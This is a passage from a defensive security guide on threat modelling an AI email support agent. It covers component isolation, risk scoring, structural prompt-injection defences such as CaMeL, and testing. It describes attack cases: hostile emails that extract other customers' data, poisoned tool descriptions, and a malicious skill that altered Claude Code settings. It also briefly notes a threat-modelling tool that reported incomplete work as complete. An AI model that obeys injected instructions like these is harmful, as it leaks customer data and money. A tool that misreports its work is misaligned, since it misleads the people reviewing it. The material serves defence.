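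Waiting also delays security fixes. If a new version repairs a flaw in the support agent's PDF reader, the old version handles another 1,500 emails during a three-day wait, and attackers can learn where the flaw is from the announcement of the fix. The company should let an employee approve an urgent fix without the wait, after confirming that an independent advisory describes the flaw. The release notes alone aren't enough, because an attacker could call a malicious version a security fix.

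A pinned package also gets no fixes until someone updates it, however long that takes, so the team has to check its component list against new advisories regularly.

### Limiting what a component can reach

Isolation limits the damage if the earlier checks fail. A program that the harness starts can usually read the same files as the harness, including stored keys. Running each component as a separate process under its own operating-system account prevents this. A container or virtual machine can add a stronger barrier.

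| Measure | Attack it would stop | Attack that would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process and account | The mail server reads the harness's stored keys | The mail server changes the text of a reply |
| File limits | The PDF script searches the machine for passwords | The script returns false text from an attachment |
| Network limits | The PDF script uploads a customer's order record | The mail server sends hidden copies through the email provider it is allowed to use |
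| Separate credentials for each server | Someone who steals the mail server's token reads the customer database | The thief reads the mail |

Components should also be unable to write to the agent's settings. *MalSkillBench* includes a real skill called project-init that added a command to Claude Code's settings. Every later session then downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

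These measures restrict programs, but a skill's instructions still enter the context and can influence every tool the model may call. Chen and colleagues say agents typically receive these instructions as if they came from the user. They suggest labelling the text as less trusted and running skills with fewer privileges, though only the reduced privileges set a firm limit.

### What the company does with each component

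| Component | Decision | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Request a fixed version and log the version the provider reports | The company can't verify which model the provider runs |
| Open-source framework | Pin every package by hash, install from a private mirror and wait three days for updates | A hijacked package that nobody detects in three days runs inside the harness |
| Mail tool server | Pin the code and tool descriptions, stop downloads at restart, and give it only a mail credential and access to the email provider | A harmful line that reviewers missed can still copy or change mail |
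| PDF skill | Keep a reviewed copy of the script, replace the instructions, turn off updates, and allow the script to read only the attachment, with no network access | A crafted attachment can make the script return misleading text |
| Refund tool | Keep it in-house, pin its packages and run it under an account that alone can read the payment key | A compromised harness can still request refunds through the refund agent |

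For the mail server, the company also compares the harness's log every night with the email provider's list of recipients, so it should notice hidden copies after about a day.

The refund tool's separate account matters most if a malicious package gets into the framework. The account prevents the package from taking the payment key and using it to bypass the daily limit, but the package could still send false refund requests up to that limit.

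Before these changes, outsiders could alter three of the five components overnight. Now only the model provider can, because the mail server and the PDF script stay the same until an employee approves a new version.

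## Ranking the threats and choosing mitigations

The support agent's team has found threats in every part of the system and can't fix them all at once. A ranking helps the company decide which threats to fix first and which to accept. Most methods combine estimates of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Both estimates are usually opinions, so a score with a decimal point can look more precise than it is.

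### Four ways to score a threat

DREAD adds up ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The method began with Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026). In the version Huang and colleagues use, each rating goes up to 10. A total of up to 10 is low, 11 to 24 medium, 25 to 39 high, and 40 to 50 critical.

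The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the analyst answers eight questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly the attack would affect confidentiality. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score, so two analysts can disagree only about the answers. But CVSS was made for known flaws in software, so a team scoring a design has to guess many of the details.

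OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS to agents. Huang (2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and the security vendor Spektion still listed that version in mid-2026. AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for the threat itself, existing mitigations and ten features of agents that can make a flaw worse. The AIVSS document includes a caveat about ordinal scales, on which a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. This also applies to DREAD.

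OWASP lists ten core risks from most to least severe, based on expert judgment. Tool misuse comes first, and manipulation of the agent's goals and instructions comes last. A single hostile email could cause both, so a team shouldn't give much weight to the gap between their rankings.

Attack trees score a whole attack. If an attack needs two independent steps with probabilities p and q, it succeeds with probability pq. If either step is enough, the probability is

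1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Few teams know how likely each attack is to succeed, so most use ratings, as in MATRA. But MATRA's formula counts only the easiest route to each objective, so it can understate the risk when there are several. For example, two independent routes that each work 30% of the time give the attacker a 51% chance of reaching the objective.

### DREAD scores for the 57 threats

Huang and colleagues listed 57 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and scored each one. Prompt injection got the maximum score of 50. They describe tool poisoning as the highest-risk route, although command injection on the tool server scored one point higher than tool poisoning. The table shows five of their results.

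| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 |
| Remote code execution on the tool server | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| AI model vulnerabilities | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 36 |
| Compromise of the host machine | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 20.5 |
| Data theft across repositories | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 18.5 |

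The sums are correct, but compromise of the host machine seems to rank too far below AI model vulnerabilities. Someone who controls the host can read its keys, rewrite the model's context and call any tool. The damage rating of 8, which stands for the loss of non-sensitive user data, is too low for that much access.

Raising the damage to 10 would only bring the total to 22.5, however. The score is low mostly because the researchers assumed a machine with a single user and a weakness that is hard to find. That may be fair for a laptop. The support agent's host serves every customer, so its team might calculate

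10 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 0 = 30,

which is high instead of medium. This is still less than 36. "AI model vulnerabilities" covers any faulty output or exploited weakness that disrupts the system, which probably happens more often than a break-in. The order may therefore be right about frequency, but it is misleading about consequences. Because DREAD adds its ratings, a threat that does no damage could in principle score 40 and count as critical.

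The score for data theft across repositories is also doubtful. It includes a 0 for reproducibility, which means "difficult or impossible", yet Invariant Labs had already demonstrated such a theft on GitHub. A reproducibility rating of 7.5, for "easy", would move the threat from medium to high.

Part of the problem is that the ratings come from different sources. Huang and colleagues scored the host's threats from their own understanding and based many of the other scores on a published list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities. The scoring also contains small errors. For example, the printed total for SQL injection is 30, but its ratings add up to 32.5.

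### How the deployment changes a score

A threat's severity also depends on where the system runs. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, scores threats in several hypothetical deployments with CVSS 3.1. Impersonation of the user scores 6.4 if the model runs in the cloud but 5.0 if it runs on the user's device, where the attacker would need malware or physical access. Both scores are rated medium, so a team that looked only at the ratings would miss the difference.

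The scoring method can affect threat ratings more than the deployment does. Moia and colleagues also scored their threats with OWASP's older Risk Rating method, which averages ratings for likelihood and for impact. Six threats were rated critical under this method and none under CVSS. The Risk Rating's labels also don't always match its numbers. When the researchers multiplied the two averages, a threat that scored 33.1 was labelled "medium", while one that scored 24.4 was labelled "high".

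Their explanation of one score change contradicts their tables. They write that wasting a user's paid tokens became more severe in the on-device scenario because the attacker no longer needed high privileges. In the tables, the general version of the threat already requires no privileges, and the score falls from 6.9 to 4.8. Teams should record the answers behind each score so that others can find such mistakes.

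### Scoring whole attacks on a healthcare system

Nagaraja and Bahsi score outcomes instead of parts of the system in their March 2026 assessment of a healthcare agent. They draw an attack tree for each of the attacker's goals, such as interfering with medical procedures. For each route to a goal, they state what must already be true, what the attacker does and what harm follows. They then rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

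| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood depends on how much medical knowledge and technical skill the easiest route requires. Direct prompt injection requires little of either, so diagnosis and medication have a likelihood rating of 4. An unauthorised procedure usually also requires a weakness in the software that assigns tasks, which lowers its rating to 3.

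This approach shows what a fix would change. If the hospital closed the easiest route, the team would rescore the outcome using the next easiest. The impact ratings are more debatable. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the mixing of patients' information a 3 because staff can often reverse the effects, but that depends on someone noticing in time. Clinicians and security experts have yet to check the scores.

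### Two analysts score the support agent

Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, use the DREAD scale above to score three of the support agent's threats as they stood before any fixes. The ratings are listed in the order of the letters in DREAD.

| Threat | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| An email extracts another customer's data | 8 + 7.5 + 10 + 2.5 + 10 = 38 | 8 + 5 + 5 + 2.5 + 5 = 25.5 |
| A changed mail server copies every reply | 8 + 5 + 2.5 + 10 + 0 = 25.5 | 8 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 8 = 41 |
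| A refund approval leaves no record | 5 + 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 0 = 15 | 5 + 10 + 10 + 2.5 + 5 = 32.5 |

Ana ranks the email first and the refund last, while Ben ranks the mail server first and the email last. They agree about damage and affected users, and disagree only about how easy each attack is. Ana thinks anyone with an email account could try the data theft. Ben expects the model to resist most hostile emails, remembers the postmark-mcp case, and knows that an employee can approve a friend's refund with one click.

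*The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes how raters give inconsistent scores without calibration, especially in the middle of the scale. Discoverability can also jump from 1 to 10 overnight if someone publishes the flaw. But Ana and Ben would still rank the three threats differently if they left discoverability out, because Ana's totals would be 28, 25.5 and 15, and Ben's would be 20.5, 33 and 27.5.

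Written examples would help Ana and Ben score threats consistently. Shostack (2019) says in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* that teams with consistent DREAD scores must have added something to the method, such as examples of what counts as a 7 or a 3. Ana and Ben particularly need examples for damage, because the scale describes lost data and broken systems but not stolen money.

They also need facts, which they could get by sending 50 test emails that ask for strangers' orders. If ten succeed, an attacker who sends 100 such emails a day would get 20 records a day, while a changed mail server would copy 500 replies a day. If nobody noticed the change for ten days, the server would expose 5,000 replies. The email attack would take 250 days to yield that many records. Ana and Ben can then discuss whether they expect more than one such server compromise for every 250 days of email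 attacks, which is easier than debating whether exploitability is 2.5 or 5.

The order of fixes also depends on how much work each one takes, which DREAD does not measure. Recording the employee's approval needs only one new flow to the log, so the team might do it first even if both analysts ranked it last.

Microsoft eventually replaced DREAD with a bug bar, a list, set in advance, of the kinds of flaw the team must fix. The Shostack + Friends Blog says the company repeatedly had trouble when DREAD scores differed from its ratings for flaws that outsiders reported. The support agent's bar could require a fix before launch for any threat that lets someone outside the company read another customer's data or get a payment they aren't owed. The email and mail server threats would then both need a fix, regardless of which ranked higher.

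In *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails*, Shostack doubts that estimating risk is an effective way to reduce it, even where the numbers are available. He is probably right for a small system with cheap fixes. The team should rank only the threats that compete for the same time or money.

### Remove, reduce, transfer or accept

Removing a threat means taking away what makes it possible. If the harness no longer stores free text in memory, nobody can plant a false refund policy there. Reducing a threat makes it less likely or less harmful, as the daily refund limit does. The team should first look for features it can remove, because a removed feature needs no monitoring.

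Transferring a threat moves the cost to someone else, for example through insurance or a contract that makes the payment provider liable for some fraud. This works better for financial losses than for leaks of personal data, since a payout doesn't make leaked addresses secret again. Accepting a threat means leaving it as it is. The person who accepts it should have authority over the possible loss, so a developer shouldn't accept the risk of a customer data leak on the company's behalf.

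### Designs that limit prompt injection by structure

To mitigate prompt injection, the team can design the agent to limit what untrusted text can influence. There are three main ways to do this, and each covers a gap in the previous one.

With a **fixed plan**, a planning model or a developer chooses the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text, and the harness runs only those calls. A hostile document can't add a payment to a plan that contains none, but it can still change the details of a planned call, such as the recipient of an email.

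Simon Willison proposed a design in 2023 in which a privileged model can call tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answer in a named variable. The privileged model can then instruct the harness to send a summary to the user without receiving the summary itself. This allows more flexible plans, but a variable may still contain an address supplied by an attacker.

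**Tracking where data came from.** CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines both ideas with labels on the data:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it.
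4. The interpreter records the sources of each value and who may read it, and passes this record on to anything computed from the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague the document that the colleague requested in their last meeting. The agent looks up the colleague's address in the meeting notes, where an attacker has replaced it. A fixed plan wouldn't stop the theft, because the plan already includes sending the document. CaMeL's interpreter can detect that the address came from notes that other people can edit and that the address's owner has no right to read the document.

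Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and other tasks with planted prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. The guarantee covers only actions that the policies forbid, so it depends on how well those policies are written. It doesn't prevent a hostile document from causing the agent to produce a false summary.

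The performance loss is larger when an agent has to look at its surroundings before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a model plan every click and its alternatives before it saw the screen. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks. An attacker could also change what was on the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan.

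*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that, besides completion rates, researchers should measure how many important actions an agent can safely take without asking a person. By that measure, an agent with strict tracking may be more useful than an unprotected one whose owner has to approve every call.

### Fitting these designs to the support agent

CaMeL trusts the user's request, but the support agent's requests arrive in emails that an attacker could have written. If the privileged model read those emails, an attacker could dictate the plan. The company therefore has to write the plans itself, for example one each for delivery questions, refund requests and changes of address.

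A quarantined model would read the email and return only a category and an order number. Code would check that the order belongs to the sender, then run the plan for that category. A second model, without tools, could draft the reply from the email and that one order, and code would send it only to the customer's verified address. The harness would call the mail tool directly, so the mail server's tool description would never enter a model's context.

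A hostile email could still lead to the wrong category or a strange reply to its own sender. The plans prevent the sender from reaching other people's orders or adding tool calls. But like the signed record, they can't stop a customer from lying about a broken parcel.

The drawback is that some emails won't fit any plan. If 8% of the 500 daily emails go to employees for this reason and each takes five minutes, employees spend an extra 200 minutes a day on them. The company can reduce that by writing more plans, though each new one needs its own review.

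### Filters and model training

Filters check for hostile text before it reaches the model or for suspicious output afterwards. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in hostile text. Both are easier than redesigning the agent, and they leave it free to handle unusual requests. Huang and colleagues suggest a filter that scans tool descriptions for terms such as "password", but an attacker can avoid a list of words by rephrasing the instruction.

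More advanced defences have also failed against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including filters and specially trained models. Its attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. These attacks took more effort than an ordinary criminal might spend on a 50-euro refund, but attackers can share a method that works.

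Newer models do resist known attacks much better, as Shaikh and Montaruli's result of 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 showed. Even that rate could matter for an agent that anyone can email. If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts would be

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one email will probably resist a copy of it. But an attacker can vary the wording, and the company can't tell in advance which version will work.

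| Defence | What it can rule out | What can still happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans | Tool calls outside the plan | Wrong details in a planned call | Unusual requests fail |
| Separate model | Untrusted text reaching the model that has tools | Wrong values in variables | More model calls |
| Data tracking | Calls that break a policy on sources or readers | False text, and anything the policy allows | Writing policies, and some failed tasks |
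| Filters | Nothing for certain | Attacks in a form the filter doesn't recognise | False alarms |
| Model training | Nothing for certain | Attacks that the model still follows | Little for the company, which depends on the provider |

Published lists of defences often don't show this difference. Moia and colleagues match 47 mitigation techniques to the attacks they address, but use the same mark whether a technique stops an attack or only weakens it, so a team that counted marks could choose three filters over one strict limit enforced in code.

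The support agent should use a well-trained model and perhaps a filter, since they reduce strange replies and wasted calls. For payments and customer data, the company should choose limits that still hold if the model follows every instruction in an email.

### The support agent's threat register

A threat register lists each threat with the company's response and the risk that remains. The entries below assume that the company adopts the fixed plans along with its earlier decisions on permissions and components.

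| Threat | Response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An email extracts another customer's data | Remove: code limits lookups to the verified sender's orders and fixes the recipient | Someone who takes over a customer's email account can read that customer's orders |
| An email obtains an undue refund | Reduce: code checks the order, price and earlier refunds, and enforces the daily limit | False claims can cost up to 1,000 euros a day |
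| A false policy enters memory | Remove: notes have fixed fields, and each customer has a separate memory | A customer can store a false preference about herself |
| A changed mail server copies replies | Reduce: pin the code, restrict its network access and compare recipients every night | A harmful line that reviewers miss can expose about a day's replies |
| A refund approval leaves no record | Remove: the refund agent logs the employee, order, amount and time | An employee can still approve a friend's refund, but the log will name her |
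| A hijacked package runs in the harness | Reduce: pin packages, wait three days and keep the payment key elsewhere | The package can read customer data and request refunds up to the daily limit |
| An email causes a long loop | Reduce: limit turns and spending for each email | Many emails together can still run up a bill |
| Refund fraud within the limit | Transfer part of it: insure against repeated losses | The company pays the excess and any claim the insurer rejects |
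| The agent gives a customer a wrong delivery date | Accept: the customer can write again | Some complaints and extra work |

The hijacked package is the most serious remaining risk, because it could read every order in the customer database without using a model. The fixed plans restrict what an email can do, but the package runs inside the code that enforces them. The company could reduce this risk by having a program outside the harness issue the per-customer database credentials.

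## Checking the threat model and keeping it current

The support agent's team has a diagram, a threat register and a decision about each component, but it still has to answer the last of Shostack's four questions, "Did we do a good job?" This is hard because nobody has a complete list of the agent's threats to compare the register with. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), which proposes an automated tool, notes that the field lacks established measures of a threat model's quality. The team can still look for gaps, test the safeguards and estimate how much it has missed.

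### Looking for gaps

The fixes have changed the agent, so the team should start by updating the diagram. The refund agent now sends approvals to the log, the PDF script runs as a separate process, and one model reads emails while another drafts replies. The log flow adds three questions. The PDF script adds 12: six for the process and three for each of its two flows. The second model also adds 12. These changes alone take the list from 97 questions to 124, and each question needs an answer or a one-line reason for dismissing it.

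Every serious threat in the register needs a response and a way to check that the response works. The check is usually a test, but for the insurance against refund fraud, someone has to read the policy and confirm that it covers payments obtained by deceiving software.

According to Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a useful description identifies the design flaw and proposes a fix, argues why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. "An attacker could tamper with memory" does none of this. A better description would explain that an email can plant a false refund policy in memory because the harness saves free text there, that other customers could then get refunds they aren't owed, and that saving only fixed fields would prevent this.

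The team also has to write down its assumptions, because they determine which threats apply. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had teams of students analyse the same publishing system. One team assumed unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed that other systems shared the storage, which added information disclosure threats. A reader of only the two threat lists couldn't tell why they differed.

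The support agent's protection against data leaks depends on the company being able to verify a sender's address. If the team records this assumption beside the threat, anyone who later changes the email provider will know to check it again.

### Turning a threat into a test

The first entry in the register is an email that extracts another customer's data. The response is code that limits lookups to the verified sender's orders. The team can test this code alone, then the whole agent.

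The code test runs without the model. A test program starts a task for an invented customer, Clara, and requests an order that belongs to another, David. The lookup must return nothing. This imitates a model that follows every instruction in a hostile email, so the result doesn't depend on how well the current model resists. The code should behave the same way every time, so the team can run each case once, and again when the code changes.

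To test the whole agent, the team gives David's order an address that appears nowhere else. The team then tries to obtain the order by sending emails from Clara's account, and searches all outgoing messages for the address. This test may reveal a route the team hadn't considered, such as an order record that also contains a previous customer's details.

A test can pass for the wrong reason. An agent that never replies leaks nothing, so Clara must also ask about her own order and get a correct answer. The team should switch off the ownership check in a test copy and confirm that the code test then fails.

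### How many runs a test needs

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email can fail in one run and succeed in the next. If the team sends 50 hostile emails through the whole agent and none gets David's address, the true success rate could still be above zero.

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the team sets this chance to 5%:

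(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above this limit, a clean series of n runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a leak | Upper limit on the success rate | Most records an attacker could expect from 100 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6 a day |
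| 300 | 1% | 1 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every ten days |

The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Running one email 300 times measures only how the agent handles that email. If the team runs 30 different emails ten times each, the 300 results aren't independent examples of what attackers might write, so a cautious team would count them as 30, which gives a limit of 10%. An attacker who adapts to the agent may write something unlike any of the 30, and repeating those emails more times wouldn't show how the agent would handle it.

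If one of 300 runs leaks the address, the team can't repeat that run and report that none leaked. The upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%, and the team has to find the cause in any case.

Establishing a low limit on the failure rate also takes many tokens. At 25,000 input tokens for an ordinary email, 3,000 runs use 75 million, as many as six days of normal work. It makes more sense to enforce firm limits in code and save most of the repeated runs for mistakes that code can't prevent, such as treating a delivery question as a refund request.

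### How much teams overlook

Tests cover only the threats that the team has found. A study by Scandariato and colleagues (2015), which involved 57 master's students over three years, suggests that beginners can miss most threats.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average size of the diagram | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Average working time per team, all members combined | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
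| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams found | 36% | 31% |

The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't reliably find more threats, and the students seemed unaware of how many they had missed.

The researchers counted a miss when a team gave no example of an applicable threat from a published set of threat trees. They weighted trivial and serious threats equally and didn't count threats outside the trees. Severity matters because Tuma and colleagues found that participants using per-element STRIDE identified more medium- and low-priority threats than those using eSTRIDE, but only half as many high-priority ones.

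The 36% figure comes from students who worked without tools, so it doesn't predict how an experienced team would do. If it did hold for the support agent, there would be 25 threats in total, and the register's nine entries would leave out 16 of them.

### Three methods in a company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried more recent methods on a real business system, the one that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 publications to eight and applied three methods, all from 2024. They then compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is older than the list for agents.

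| Risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption, such as runaway costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency, meaning too much power to act | No | No | No |
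| Improper output handling, system prompt leakage and misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth risk didn't apply to this system. A "yes" means only that the method raised at least one threat of that kind, and it may have missed others.

The study's narrow scope may explain part of the gap, because the researchers examined only the processes that use a model and the flows next to them. But a wider scope alone wouldn't have closed it, because none of the methods had a catalogue of supply-chain threats or a way to draw third-party components. The result is weak evidence about newer methods. OWASP's later list for agents, for instance, includes supply-chain vulnerabilities. A team that uses one of the 2024 methods should add a permission table and a component table.

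Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, in all seven areas of the survey. They hadn't applied the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. One wrote that without help, the team wouldn't have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. To adopt such a method, the seven wanted templates, short training sessions, links to their ticket system and clear ownership.

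### What automated tools find

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested two tools on applications with 70 known flaws that developers had planted for training. One is a banking application, and ten of its 63 flaws are in its AI customer support. The researchers gave each tool the diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws.

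Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5, covered 65 of the 70 flaws. The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, covered 39 and missed all ten in the AI customer support. A team that uses the Microsoft tool for an agent should therefore expect to need another method to find threats specific to AI.

ThreMoLIA's score is less impressive than it looks. With only a diagram of the bank, it covered 46 of the 63 flaws. Its best result combined the output from two settings with extra documentation. The researchers also didn't count false alarms, so a tool could have scored 70 out of 70 by listing every conceivable threat.

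The same data can be used to test a simple way of estimating what a team has missed. If two independent analyses find a and b threats, with m in common, the estimated total is ab/m. ThreMoLIA covered 54 of the bank's flaws in one setting, 52 in the other and 58 in total, so 48 were in both. The estimate is

54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5,

but the true number was 63. The formula gave too low a number because both settings missed some of the same flaws. Two colleagues who analyse the support agent separately could use it too, but should expect the real total to be higher.

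*STRIDE GPT*, the program that Aviv and colleagues ran on their payment system, works from a written description, a diagram or source code. It produces a list of threats, DREAD scores, attack trees and draft test cases. According to its version history, an earlier version left two of six services out of its plan for a practice application and still reported the analysis as complete. Version 0.20 corrects this and checks each piece of code it quotes against the original file. The check catches invented quotations, but the program can still draw a wrong conclusion from real code. Verreydt and colleagues also show an entry in which STRIDE GPT lists logging login attempts as a threat, although it is a defence.

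TITO, Leath and Huang's code scanner, takes about three seconds to scan their example agent. It can examine every proposed code change and block any that introduces a severe enough threat. It can also report only the threats a change introduces, so developers don't have to reread old warnings. Leath and Huang say that teams using TITO start adding checks earlier, but they give no figures.

Some researchers also use models to grade the results. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a program that generates attack trees. It reports that a judge from another model family agreed with the main panel of models within one grade in 97.6% of cases. The grading was therefore consistent, but the models may make the same mistakes, and the researchers didn't measure how often the program invented threats.

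### How well models apply STRIDE

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025) tested how well five general-purpose models assign STRIDE categories to six threats to 5G phone networks. The models usually labelled eavesdropping only as information disclosure, missing that an attacker could replay the intercepted traffic, which adds spoofing and tampering. An agent's threat model also needs to trace an attack's later consequences, since a false note in memory does its damage after it is stored.

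Some of the models' errors are debatable. Every model labelled the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, which fits the usual definition, but the reference answer was information disclosure.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, repeated the task with eight small open models. Extra training on security or telecommunications didn't consistently help. In the 26 configurations without random sampling, the best F1 score, reduced for unusable answers, was 68.75%. The reference answers contain 14 of the 36 possible labels, so a program that assigned all six categories to every threat would score

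2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 22) = 56%.

Only three of the 26 configurations did better than that. But the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about today's leading models.

Finding threats matters more than labelling them. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some not on the list, but their analyses lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's. Newer models may do better.

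### What a person still has to check

A post on Shostack + Friends calls one threat model written by a language model bad, but credible enough to convince a non-expert. The reviewer therefore has to know both security and the system.

For the support agent, the reviewer should compare the tool's diagram with the programs that are running, because a tool can't analyse a service that nobody described. She should trace each serious threat along its path and discard those that can't happen. She also has to add what the documents leave out, such as employees' habit of approving refunds for colleagues' friends. A tool can suggest that a loss of 1,000 euros a day is acceptable, but someone with authority over the money has to decide.

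### When to reopen the model

Leath and Huang warn that even a thorough threat model soon becomes outdated as developers add tools, edit the standing instructions or connect a new kind of memory. The team should revisit the threat model whenever one of six kinds of event occurs.

| Event | How the team notices | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Someone proposes a change to the code or settings | Update the diagram and permission table, and search for new paths |
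| Changed tool description | Its hash no longer matches the approved one | Read the new text and test the tool |
| New model version | The provider announces it, or the version in the log changes | Repeat the whole-agent tests |
| New data source | Someone adds a lookup, a document collection or a database field | List who can write the new text and where it goes |
| Wider permission | Someone requests a broader credential or a higher limit | Recalculate the worst loss and ask for approval again |
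| Incident elsewhere | A supplier, security advisory or news report describes it | Compare each step of the attack with the diagram, and add a test if it could work |

A code scanner would miss several of these events because a remote server can change a tool description, and a provider can change a model, without any edit to the company's code. The harness logs hashes and model versions, which reveal these changes.

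A new model version also resets the count of test runs. If the old version passed 300 runs, the 1% limit applies only to that version. Tests of limits enforced in code remain valid, which is another reason to prefer such limits.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose regenerating the threat model automatically when someone adds a component, then having people review it at their next session. That delay may be acceptable for a tool that looks up opening hours. If the new tool can move money or read customer data, people should review the threat model before the agent can use the tool.

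### Who should own the model

One named person should own the threat model. For the support agent, this should be the engineer who leads its development, because she approves new tools and permissions and will hear about most changes before they happen. A central security team might learn of them only after release. But she also has deadlines, so a security specialist should review her decisions about serious threats.

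Unfinished fixes should go in the same ticket system as other work, each with an owner and a due date. The lead engineer should also assign someone to follow security advisories for every supplier in the component table. Even if no event prompts an update, the team should review the threat model every six months, because someone may have widened a permission without telling the lead engineer.
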